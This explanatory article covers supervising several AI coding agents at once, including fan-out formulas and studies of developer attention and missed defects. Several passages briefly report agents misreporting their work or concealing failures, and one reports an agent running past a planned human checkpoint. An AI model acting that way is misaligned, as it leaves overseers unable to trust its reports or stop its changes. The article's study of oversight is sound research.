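# Supervising several AI coding agents at once: the human's cognitive load and the integration gaps that review misses

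## Directing several coding agents: how the work runs

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read, write and run code over many steps without a person directing each one. A developer can describe a search box for a customer page in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and corrects its errors. Because an agent can work for a while before it needs input, one developer can keep several going. This developer is the director, who assigns the work, answers the agents' questions and decides what to accept. Each agent run in progress under the same director is a parallel session. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which one session builds a web page feature, another fixes a server bug and a third writes tests. The developer answers a question about the bug while the other sessions continue.

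In 2025, running several coding agents at once was still a novelty. Gergely Orosz's *New trend* described engineers experimenting with it, but the only successful users Orosz had heard of were senior engineers. According to Lyons's *Using Multiple Coding Agents, Part I*, most developers that year had their agents make one set of changes at a time, although the tools already allowed more. Agent use in general has since grown. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share of respondents who use AI agents daily at work, for programming or anything else, rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who already ran parallel sessions regularly, usually two to four at once. The interviewees estimated that 45% of their coding happened in parallel sessions and 49% in single ones. The researchers had recruited them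 because they worked this way, so the figures describe adopters, not developers in general.

### Branches, tests, diffs and pull requests

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and a record of their earlier versions. A version-control tool, usually git, maintains the record. To change something without disturbing everyone else, a developer opens a branch, a separate line of versions that starts identical to the shared code.

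Parallel agents also need separate folders, since two sessions in one folder can overwrite each other's files. The usual solution is a git worktree, which Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* defines as a separate working directory with its own files and branch but the same repository history. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a new worktree starts from the project's main branch by default, so it lacks the other sessions' unfinished work. Some heavy users still share one folder. Simon Willison, a software engineer who keeps public notes on parallel agents, quotes Peter Steinberger, who ran most of his agents in the same folder because it got work done fastest.

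A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected one. An agent can run a project's tests after each edit and keep correcting the code until they pass. Passing tests are weaker evidence of working code than they seem. Osmani points out in *The Code Agent Orchestra* (2026) that agents can write valid tests that miss important cases, and that tests that passed before a change may not catch what it breaks.

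When the work on a branch is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review before they join the shared code. Reviewers normally see the diff, a display of the lines that were added, changed or removed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changes and attach comments to particular lines. The author revises, and the reviewers accept, reject or wait for another round. This procedure developed from code inspection, a heavier process that required a meeting and fixed roles such as moderator. If the pull request is accepted, the branch is merged, meaning that its changes are added to the shared code.

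### One change from design to merge

In this invented example, an online shop can refund a whole order but not part of one. Its director wants partial refunds, so that a customer who paid 90 euros for three equally priced items can return one and get 30 euros back. The director gives the job to three language models: a designer, an implementer and a reviewer.

**Design.** The director writes down what the feature must do, which files matter and how to tell that it works. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed prepared much the same material before starting a session. The designer model reads the shop's code and returns a plan for a new module that will take an order and a list of returned items, calculate the refund, instruct the payment provider and record the refund. Orders in the shop's database already have a status such as "paid" or "refunded", and the module will give an order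 a new one, "partly refunded". The plan leaves open whether the customer also gets back part of the shipping charge. The director decides against refunding any of it and approves the rest of the plan.

Practitioners consider this approval important because a plan is easier to change than finished code. In a demonstration Osmani describes, an agent planned a "favorites" feature but left out the step that adapts the existing database to it. The lead agent rejected the plan before any code existed.

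**Implementation.** The implementer model receives the approved plan and works in its own worktree. It writes the module and its tests, runs the tests and fixes what fails. The director can do other work in the meantime, within limits. Long and colleagues' interviewees named four signals that made them return to a session: the agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking suspiciously long. They often missed the questions and errors, and later found that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer.

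The implementer may also stop to ask permission for an action, such as running a command that resets the test database. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, treat such approvals as a separate duty from code review. This separation makes sense because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code that the director later inspects.

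**Review.** The reviewer model looks for faults in the plan and the diff. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, includes a critic for this, described in *About the rubber duck agent*. The critic can read the whole codebase but cannot edit it. It ignores style, sorts its findings by severity and leaves the main agent to decide what to do about them. It runs on a different model from the one that did the work, on the theory that a model checking its own output will miss the same things it missed when producing it.

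In the shop, the reviewer finds that the module rounds the tax on a returned item the wrong way. The implementer corrects the rounding and adds a test for it. The director then opens the pull request and reads the diff, which contains the new module, its tests, the new status and a button on the order page. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected diffs, while 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks.

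**Merge.** All tests pass and the code matches the plan, so the director merges it. Organisations disagree about whether a person must make this decision. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a security organisation, and Debian, an operating-system project, require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

### Three ways to arrange the agents

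The refund job gives different models different roles in one task. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 41% used different models at different stages, such as planning and implementation. GitHub's critic at first used a GPT model to check a Claude model's work, and GitHub (2026) extended it in May so that Claude could also check GPT. Most of the work runs in sequence, because the implementer needs the design and the reviewer needs the code. A director gets parallel sessions by running several of these sequences at once.

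More often, parallel work means separate agents on separate tasks. The agents need no information about one another, and the director is the only link between them. The screen in Anthropic's *Agent view* suits this arrangement because it lists independent sessions under the headings "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". The hard part is finding tasks that are truly separate. Long and colleagues' planning tool checks for two obstacles. The first is that two tasks may edit the same file. For example, page numbering and a new export button may both require changes to one ticket-handling file, so one task should wait for the other. The second is that one task may need another's result, as when tests of a retry feature depend on how many retries the feature allows. One of their interviewees misjudged how to divide the work and spent longer reconciling the versions than it would have taken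 to do the tasks in sequence.

The director can also hand the coordination to a lead agent. In the simplest version, one session starts helper agents that each do a side job and return a summary. Lyons recommends this for carrying out a plan that the developer has already reviewed. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a more elaborate, still experimental version. A lead divides the project, the other agents take tasks from a shared list and message one another, and the lead combines the results. Willison's notes from January 2026 describe a much larger experiment at Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Planner agents created tasks for hundreds of workers, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. The agents produced a working but glitchy web browser of more than a million lines of code.

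A lead agent spares the director many small decisions, but it also moves checks out of the director's view. In Osmani's March 2026 account of agent teams, the lead reviews each teammate's plan and rejects bad ones. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software approves a teammate's plan as soon as it is submitted, without the lead's review. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts. A director relying on the older account would expect a design review that no longer happens.

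### Supervisory load

Supervisory load is the mental work of planning tasks for agents, tracking their progress, answering their questions, switching between them and judging their results. Long and colleagues divide most of it into coordination (splitting the work and keeping the pieces apart) and monitoring (noticing what each session is doing and whether it needs help). The supervisor also has to decide whether each result is right.

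Even a session that runs undisturbed for half an hour adds to the director's load, because the director still has to remember what it is for, what it may touch and what depends on it. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees gave instructions in one window, switched to another, and on returning could neither remember the instructions nor find them. In February 2026, Willison reported losing an entire feature that he knew he had had the day before. He did not know which branch, folder or cloud machine it was in, and finally recovered it from an agent's session logs. Agents' questions add to the load because they arrive when the agents need answers, whether or not the director is free. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once, and identifies the human's decision load as the limit on parallel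 work.

Status screens help with tracking but less with judging, which requires understanding code the director didn't write. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, told Orosz that he had cut back on parallel agents because his mind could review only so much.

### Integration gaps

An integration gap is a defect in how parts work together that a reviewer can't see by looking at any one part alone.

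The rounding error in the refund module was a bug inside a component, so a careful reading or a test of that module alone could reveal it.

A merge conflict arises when two branches change the same lines in different ways. If another session had meanwhile redesigned the order page where the implementer put its button, git might have been unable to combine the two versions. It would then have stopped the merge and marked the lines for someone to resolve. According to Augment Code, a vendor of coding tools, worktrees only postpone such conflicts until the merge, when git detects them.

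Git merges branches by comparing their text, so it can miss conflicts in what the code does. For example, one session might rename the function that calculates shipping costs while another session, in a different file, adds a call to the function under its old name. Each diff is correct for its own session's copy of the code. Because the edits do not overlap, git merges both branches without warning, and the combined program breaks.

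The same kind of gap can arise between new code and code that nobody touched. GitHub reports a case from its trials of the critic model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems from open-source projects. After a change to the forum software NodeBB, the software no longer wrote an entry to a data store, but three other files still read that entry. The email confirmation screen and the associated cleanup would have failed silently once the change went live. The critic caught the mismatch, which showed up only when the new code was compared with the files that depended on it.

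Legacy code is existing code that a change does not edit, and it is often old and thinly documented. A downstream consumer is any code, job, report or person that uses what the changed component produces. Impact analysis is the search for everything a change can affect, done by tracing calls, data and configuration.

The invented shop has such a downstream consumer, a short program written years ago that reads the order table every night and sends the finance department a revenue figure. The designer's plan did not mention it. Nobody edited it during the refund work, so it does not appear in the diff, and the refund module's tests do not run it. On the night after the merge, it reads the order table, in which some orders now have the status "partly refunded".

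## How many agents one person can supervise: models from supervisory control

A director has to go looking for a program like the shop's nightly revenue report, and may not have time when several other sessions are waiting. Researchers in supervisory control, the study of people who oversee automated systems and step in when needed, have long asked how many robots or drones one person can handle. They arrived at a short formula that also works for coding agents if it includes review time.

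### The fan-out model

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. In their simplest example, a robot drives in a fixed direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to the robot before leaving it again. The formula is:

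fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes on its own and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the director can give four other agents 5 minutes each, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. At any moment, the director is attending to one agent while the other four work.

Olsen and Goodrich put "interaction effort" in the denominator of the fan-out formula because an observer can't tell an operator who is thinking about a robot from one who is daydreaming. To estimate this effort, they proposed adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, taking that number of robots as the fan-out, and solving the formula for the effort. Olsen and Wood later did this in *Fan-out*, using a robot's activity time in place of its neglect time.

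Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as instructions. They thought understanding the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. It also takes more effort as the number of robots grows, so the formula overestimates fan-out for large teams if it uses an interaction time measured with one or two robots.

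A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic and can then reason on its own for a long time. Writing those orders might take so much effort that the operator is worse off. The same problem arises if a director spends the morning writing a detailed specification so that a coding agent can work all afternoon.

### Waiting time

The original formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption by adding waiting time:

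fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to a loss of situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next).

To measure these waits, they had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to strike ground targets. Each participant had one of four levels of software support, ranging from a table of times and targets to software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed an easier and a harder half-hour session.

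Unnoticed problems caused a mean wait of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with the other versions. Operators did worst with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

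The experiment had three people per level and always used four drones, so its percentages are only rough and it didn't test the predicted capacities directly. The large gap between the two kinds of delay is more informative. It also fits reports from Long and colleagues' interviewees that coding agents sometimes sat idle because the developer had missed a question.

### Adding review to the calculation

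In the example above, the director's 5 minutes cover instructions and questions but not reading the code. If review takes another 10 minutes, the interaction time is 15 minutes and the fan-out drops from 5 to 20/15 + 1 = 2.3. If the director also needs 3 minutes to remember what the session was for and where it stood, the interaction time is 18 minutes and the fan-out is 2.1.

Supervising two such agents would take 36 minutes of every 38-minute cycle, so the director would be busy 95% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, even two agents are too many in this example, although with only one the director would be idle for about half of each cycle.

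### Why longer runs add little

Agents can work alone for longer than they used to, but a two-hour run usually leaves more code to review than a 20-minute one. If the agent ran for 120 minutes and still needed only 18 minutes of attention, the formula would give a fan-out of 7.7, and any extra review time would lower that figure.

To take this into account, let T be the length of a run in minutes. Let c be the attention that each run needs regardless of its length, and k the minutes of review per minute of agent work. Then the interaction time is c + kT, and:

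fan-out = 1 + T / (c + kT)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by T gives 1 + 1/(c/T + k). As runs get longer, c/T shrinks towards zero and the fan-out approaches 1 + 1/k but never exceeds it. In the example, c is 8 minutes (5 for instructions and questions, 3 for recovering context) and k is 0.5 (10 minutes of review for 20 minutes of work), so the ceiling is 3. The table shows the fan-out for this k and two lower values, with c fixed at 8 minutes.

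| Length of run | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 60 minutes | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 120 minutes | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 480 minutes | 2.9 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Ceiling | 3 | 5 | 11 |

At k = 0.5, making the run six times as long raises the fan-out only from 2.1 to 2.8, while halving the review time of a two-hour run raises the fan-out from 2.8 to 4.2.

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, reaches the same conclusion from Amdahl's law. Under this law, the part of a computing job that must run in sequence limits how much faster the job can go, however many processors share the rest. Osmani treats the director's judgement as the sequential part of agent work. The two arguments are mathematically the same. The director's share of one agent's cycle is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time, and Amdahl's maximum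 speed-up is 1 divided by this share, which equals the fan-out.

The ceiling depends on review time growing in proportion to the length of the run, which isn't always the case. An agent may spend an hour hunting for a bug and then change three lines. If review time grows more slowly than the run, k falls as runs get longer, and the fan-out can keep rising. Review time can also grow faster than the run, raising k, when an agent builds a large feature whose parts affect one another, because the reviewer has to check the connections as well as the parts.

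### What would lower k

Osmani recommends having agents produce evidence that their work is correct, such as a passing test or a screenshot, and estimates that this can cover "the boring 80%" of what needs verifying. If it removed 80% of the review time in the example, k would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the ceiling would rise from 3 agents to 11. This is optimistic, because tests can pass while missing important cases.

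The type of task matters too. Osmani delegates isolated work to background agents, which often need a person only at the end. He does not run several complicated bugs or design problems in parallel, because most of that work is judgement.

Some AI systems also need less review than others of similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. A director therefore can't infer k from an accuracy score.

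Reviewing less thoroughly lowers k on paper, but it can add work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which AI drafts take almost no human time to produce but all need the same reviewers. The human time for a task is the review time plus the time for any extra work caused by an error that review misses. Suppose saving 5 minutes of review raises the chance of a two-hour repair by 5 percentage points. This adds 6 minutes of expected repair time, so the director loses a minute on average. Integration gaps fit this pattern well because they can take a long time to trace to their cause.

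Other measures reduce c, which matters most when runs are short. Osmani suggests reviewing several agents' results in one sitting instead of returning to each from unrelated work. Better reminders could also help. In Parnin and DeLine's laboratory study, *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010), programmers who returned to interrupted tasks with an automatic summary or timeline of their earlier work completed them at twice the rate of programmers who had only their own notes.

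Reported numbers of agents vary as widely as the values in the table. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that Claude Code users mostly run one or two at once, while Mergify's *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* describes how its writer went from two to as many as a dozen in eleven weeks. By the formula, a person can keep up with a dozen agents only if k is below about 0.09, which is roughly five minutes of review per hour of agent work.

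### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures time but not the quality of the director's decisions, so a careful 10-minute review and a distracted one count the same. Cummings and Mitchell's correction has the same limitation. It counts lost situation awareness as a delay, but a director who has lost track of a session can also quickly approve the wrong thing.

**Resuming interrupted work.** The 3 minutes for recovering context in the example may be too few. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. The programmers resumed coding within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of the sessions, and started editing without first visiting other places in the code in only 7%. Unlike these programmers, who were returning to their own work, a director returns to code that an agent has changed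 in the meantime.

Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long drone operators took to reorient themselves, but couldn't because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, not when they understood its situation. They therefore counted reorientation as part of interaction time and called for further research.

People who work with reliable automation tend to check it less than they should, a problem called automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that it occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Someone supervising several coding agents works under these conditions, because reading one agent's diff closely takes attention away from the others.

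A recent laboratory experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), looked for similar lapses in people supervising a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants supervised the agent on six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, and for two others its code visibly failed the checks that came with the task. In the remaining two, its code contained a silent defect, an error that those checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

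They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fan-out would be higher if calculated from the quicker reviews, but those were the reviews that failed.

Participants supervised only one agent at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse people do with several. But it shows that people can confidently miss defects even when they aren't overloaded. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

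**Declining vigilance.** Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that a warning may restore it only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Over the whole session, participants caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure.

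All these effects make a single average interaction time misleading. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) criticizes systems that send alerts to human reviewers as if their capacity were constant. It proposes estimating a submarine crew's capacity from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and sending fewer low-value alerts when the crew is busy. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test. A similar scheme for directors would need to detect when a person has stopped reading properly, and keyboard activity is a poor guide. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

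### How far the robot model applies to code

A drone operator can see much of what matters at a glance. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, a map showed each drone's position and, by colour, what it was doing. Operators still overlooked problems, but the map showed when a drone had flown into a danger zone. A coding agent that writes to the wrong database table can look just like one that writes to the right table, and a status screen will list both as completed. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) notes that one turn in the chat window can cover several steps, from interpreting the request to choosing an operation and carrying it out.

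This makes neglect time uncertain. By definition, it ends when the agent's work stops being useful, but with code the director may not find out until review, an hour later. Olsen and Goodrich saw a milder form of this problem in robots, which can move quickly towards a target while heading into a dead end. A director who trusts the agent's apparent progress will overestimate neglect time and therefore fan-out.

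Waiting does less harm in software than with drones. A drone that waits may miss its target or fly into danger, while a finished branch can usually wait overnight. The correction for waiting time therefore matters less for finished work, though an agent that has stopped with a question produces nothing until someone answers it.

But a queue only helps with temporary peaks. Suppose four agents each do one-hour runs back to back, with c at 8 and k at 0.5. Each run needs 38 minutes of the director's attention, so the four need 152 minutes per hour. The director has at most 60, so the backlog grows by at least 92 minutes every hour. The waiting branches also go out of date as other people change the code they will be merged into.

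Unlike the robots in these studies, coding agents can answer questions about their own work. A director who has forgotten why a session exists can ask for a summary, which should make it easier to recover context. Asking the agent is less useful for judging the result. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could question the agent and still missed most of the silent defects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents may also describe their actions wrongly or conceal failures in their reports. An answer reduces review time safely only if the director can check it, for example by running a command that reproduces the claimed result.

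The timing of the work also differs from the formula, which treats attention as a block that follows each period of neglect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the software developers it studied oversee agents from configuration and planning through ongoing verification. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues more generally that models of supervisory control usually assume clear turns and so fit poorly when agents run continuously. That assumption is reasonable for the sessions described so far, in which an agent works and then stops for its director, but it would fail for hundreds of agents that never stop.

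The most serious mismatch for integration gaps is the assumption that the machines are independent. Cummings and Mitchell's four drones had separate routes and targets, but parallel sessions in one repository can break each other's code, so the director has to check combinations as well as individual results. Three sessions form 3 pairs, and six form 15. Most pairs may need only a glance, but the formula has no term for any of them, or for legacy code that no agent touched. Even 2.1 is therefore an upper limit that assumes the pieces fit together.

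### The case that agent design neglects the overseer

Better tools could reduce c and k in the formula, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers of agents have largely failed to build them. Companies measure agents by speed, accuracy and the amount of work they complete, and leave oversight to the user, who must pursue a goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee what could go wrong, all at once. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool output faster than anyone can read them. Frequent requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

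They argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that as machines take over routine work, people lose the practice and knowledge of the system they need when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as signs of success when training the next model, a tired overseer's approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

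*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report from a software project, describes how a person can be left out of the process. With older tools that completed a line of code at a time, the developer saw every change before it entered the code, but an agent can finish and save a series of changes before the planned checkpoint. The team had written the checkpoint as a preference, and the agent went past it. The team's remedy was a gate where the agent has to stop.

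Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the workplace. An interface could ask overseers to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation. An employer could rotate people between tasks, or plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The employer could also check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing how they work to score well on the metric.

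Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They respond that explanations can be wrong and that people seldom read them closely. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this an unproven assumption about future systems, and note that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now.

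The evidence that current tools support review poorly is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents erodes a programmer's ability to supervise. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants mostly missed defects that the supplied checks did not reveal, and directors regularly overlook agents that are waiting for them. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for erosion comes from other kinds of work or from self-reports. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents named the erosion of their own understanding of the code as a leading concern, but this doesn't measure whether their understanding declined. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with AI agents and their success at fixing silent defects, but a single test of 36 people can't settle whether ability declines gradually. If the decline is real, k will rise over the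 years for a director who no longer writes code, because reviewing equally well will take longer.

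## Experiments with developers who run agents in parallel

The fan-out model estimates how many agents a director can keep busy, but it needs figures for attention and review. Long and colleagues collected some of the first evidence on how developers divide their attention when running several coding agents at once. In June 2026 they interviewed the 14 developers mentioned earlier. They then built a tool, ParallelPilot, around the habits those developers described, and tested it in August with 16 developers.

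### How many sessions developers run

Eight of the 14 interviewees typically ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described assigning small, unrelated issues to 20 cloud sessions. Half the group were doctoral research interns, and ten had run sessions in parallel more than 30 times.

Developers usually started a second session because the first had left them with nothing to do. One interviewee compared this idle time to waiting for code to compile. Developers running five or six sessions no longer had to wait, because they almost always had a question to answer or an agent to redirect.

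All 14 developers said that supervising parallel agents took effort. They missed agents' questions and errors, and lost track of which session was working on which feature.

### Five practices

Long and colleagues grouped the interviewees' ways of coping into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

When planning, developers often chose one main task to follow closely and others to check later. Nine had reusable instructions for preparing each session.

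Isolating means preventing sessions from interfering with each other. Eleven interviewees divided the work so that no agent would touch another's output. Two ran parallel sessions only on separate projects, and one accepted overlaps and resolved the merge conflicts afterwards.

Seven interviewees logged decisions and results in text files that they could reread or give to the next session. These logs make it easier to return to a project, but developers can end up reading them instead of the code. One interviewee said the files helped to recover the state of a project and added, "I'm not looking at code."

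Ten interviewees arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With either arrangement, interviewees often missed an update when they turned away even briefly.

Triaging means deciding which session needs attention now. Developers looked for a spinner that had stopped, or noticed when a deployment that should take two or three minutes had run for more than ten.

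### The ParallelPilot experiment

ParallelPilot runs beside the developer's usual coding agent and supports all five practices. Its planning screen uses a language model to find tasks that conflict or depend on one another, then proposes an order and an agent for each. The default plan uses three agents. A logger keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length summary of its decisions and a one-line status. A dashboard sorts the tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A language model reads the logs, and if it detects a question, an error or a long silence, the task's card turns yellow and blinks. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result before the task moves to "Done".

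Each of the 16 developers worked on two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone, for up to 20 minutes per project. In this within-subjects design, a fast programmer raises the results for both set-ups. Long and colleagues also varied which project and which set-up came first. With Copilot alone, participants could still open several sessions, create worktrees and ask for a plan. All had tried parallel work before, but 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it.

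One project was an almost empty dating application and the other was a partly built shopping application. Each had six tickets, which are written requests for a change with completion criteria. Two tickets required edits to the same file, two were linked because one depended on the other, and two were independent. One ticket in each project also required a product decision, such as how the dating application should match people.

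| Measure (averages unless noted) | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Minutes on task | 16.33 | 13.76 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
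| Felt in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants finished about 36% more tickets in 16% less time, which raised throughput by 63%, measured in tickets per minute. Among the six to eight participants who finished all six tickets both times, the average time fell from 15.87 to 12.43 minutes, a smaller throughput gain of about 28%.

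The rise in concurrent agents, from 2.31 to 3.25 on average, is harder to interpret because ParallelPilot proposed three agents by default, and participants may have just accepted that number. Afterwards they thought they could comfortably supervise an average of 4.00 agents with ParallelPilot and 2.56 without it, but these were guesses after a short session on small projects.

The experiment tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show which part helped. Exploratory correlations among the 16 participants hint that it may have been the planning. Those whose ratings of coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets finished and in throughput. Improved ratings of monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with finishing more work.

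Some of the benefit may have come from the advice participants received as well as from the software. Before using ParallelPilot, they watched a five-minute video about the tool and the five practices. Six of the eight who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working with Copilot alone, for example by asking which tasks would edit the same file. If anything, this carryover would have made the tool's advantage look smaller.

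### What counted as a finished ticket

To score the tickets, Long and colleagues compared the session recordings with the resulting code and confirmed that each change reported as complete had been made. This "lightweight implementation check", as they call it, can catch a ticket that an agent falsely reported as done, but it could miss a subtle error in a feature.

Participants also didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge branches. In the earlier example, adding review time lowered the fan-out from 5 to 2.3. The experiment's figure of 3.25 agents is therefore the number of sessions people kept going, and they might have managed fewer if they had needed to vouch for the code.

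The tickets did little to test how agents handle legacy code. The shopping application already had a working sign-in and a way to look up friends' purchases, and some tickets, such as recording login history and changing passwords, had to work with the existing sign-in. But Long and colleagues report no test of whether a change broke existing code. An agent could have recorded logins correctly while breaking the sign-in in some unusual case, and the ticket could still have counted as finished. The dating application had almost no existing code to break. In both projects, the built-in dependencies were between new tasks, and a planning tool can find such dependencies by reading the tickets.

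This kind of design works well for measuring short-run throughput and reported effort. It can't detect a defect that appears weeks later, when a monthly job first runs on the new data. It also can't show whether directors tire over months, or how they would cope with an old system with undocumented behaviour. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their results may understate even the burden of returning to a session, because people forget little in 20 minutes.

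### Better awareness without more control

Participants reported becoming much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but their sense of control and their success at redirecting agents did not improve significantly. With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. But it did detect the large gain in reported awareness, so it would probably have detected a similar gain in control.

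The difference makes sense because an alert about a stalled agent doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants had no preference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

The tool also removed some useful work. Two participants said that checking each session by hand used to refresh their memory of what the agent was doing. Another noticed a tendency to move ahead with the plan and inspect less. Similarly, ratings for awareness of overall progress rose from 3.44 to 6.06, while those for awareness of what each agent was working on rose only from 4.00 to 5.06. The smaller gain fell just short of significance after a correction for testing many measures.

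ParallelPilot thus relieves one of two burdens that developers find about equally demanding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar limit with agents that operate a computer for the user. A new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but they did not judge whether the agent had succeeded meaningfully more accurately.

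Requiring evidence for each report of progress can make a status screen more informative. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool with this requirement, which about 30 members of their laboratory use. An agent that finishes a task must list its result and the supporting files. The software checks that the files exist and haven't changed, then updates the project's progress against a checklist written by a separate agent. The check confirms that there is evidence to inspect, but not that the result is right.

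In November 2026, one workspace in the laboratory held 36 projects, ten of them blocked or waiting for a decision. One hardware project had passed all 30 component checks but was only 25% complete, because integration and configuration were unfinished and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. A screen that counted only component checks would have shown it as finished. Ye and colleagues plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table but have so far reported only their own experience.

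### Leaving an agent to work

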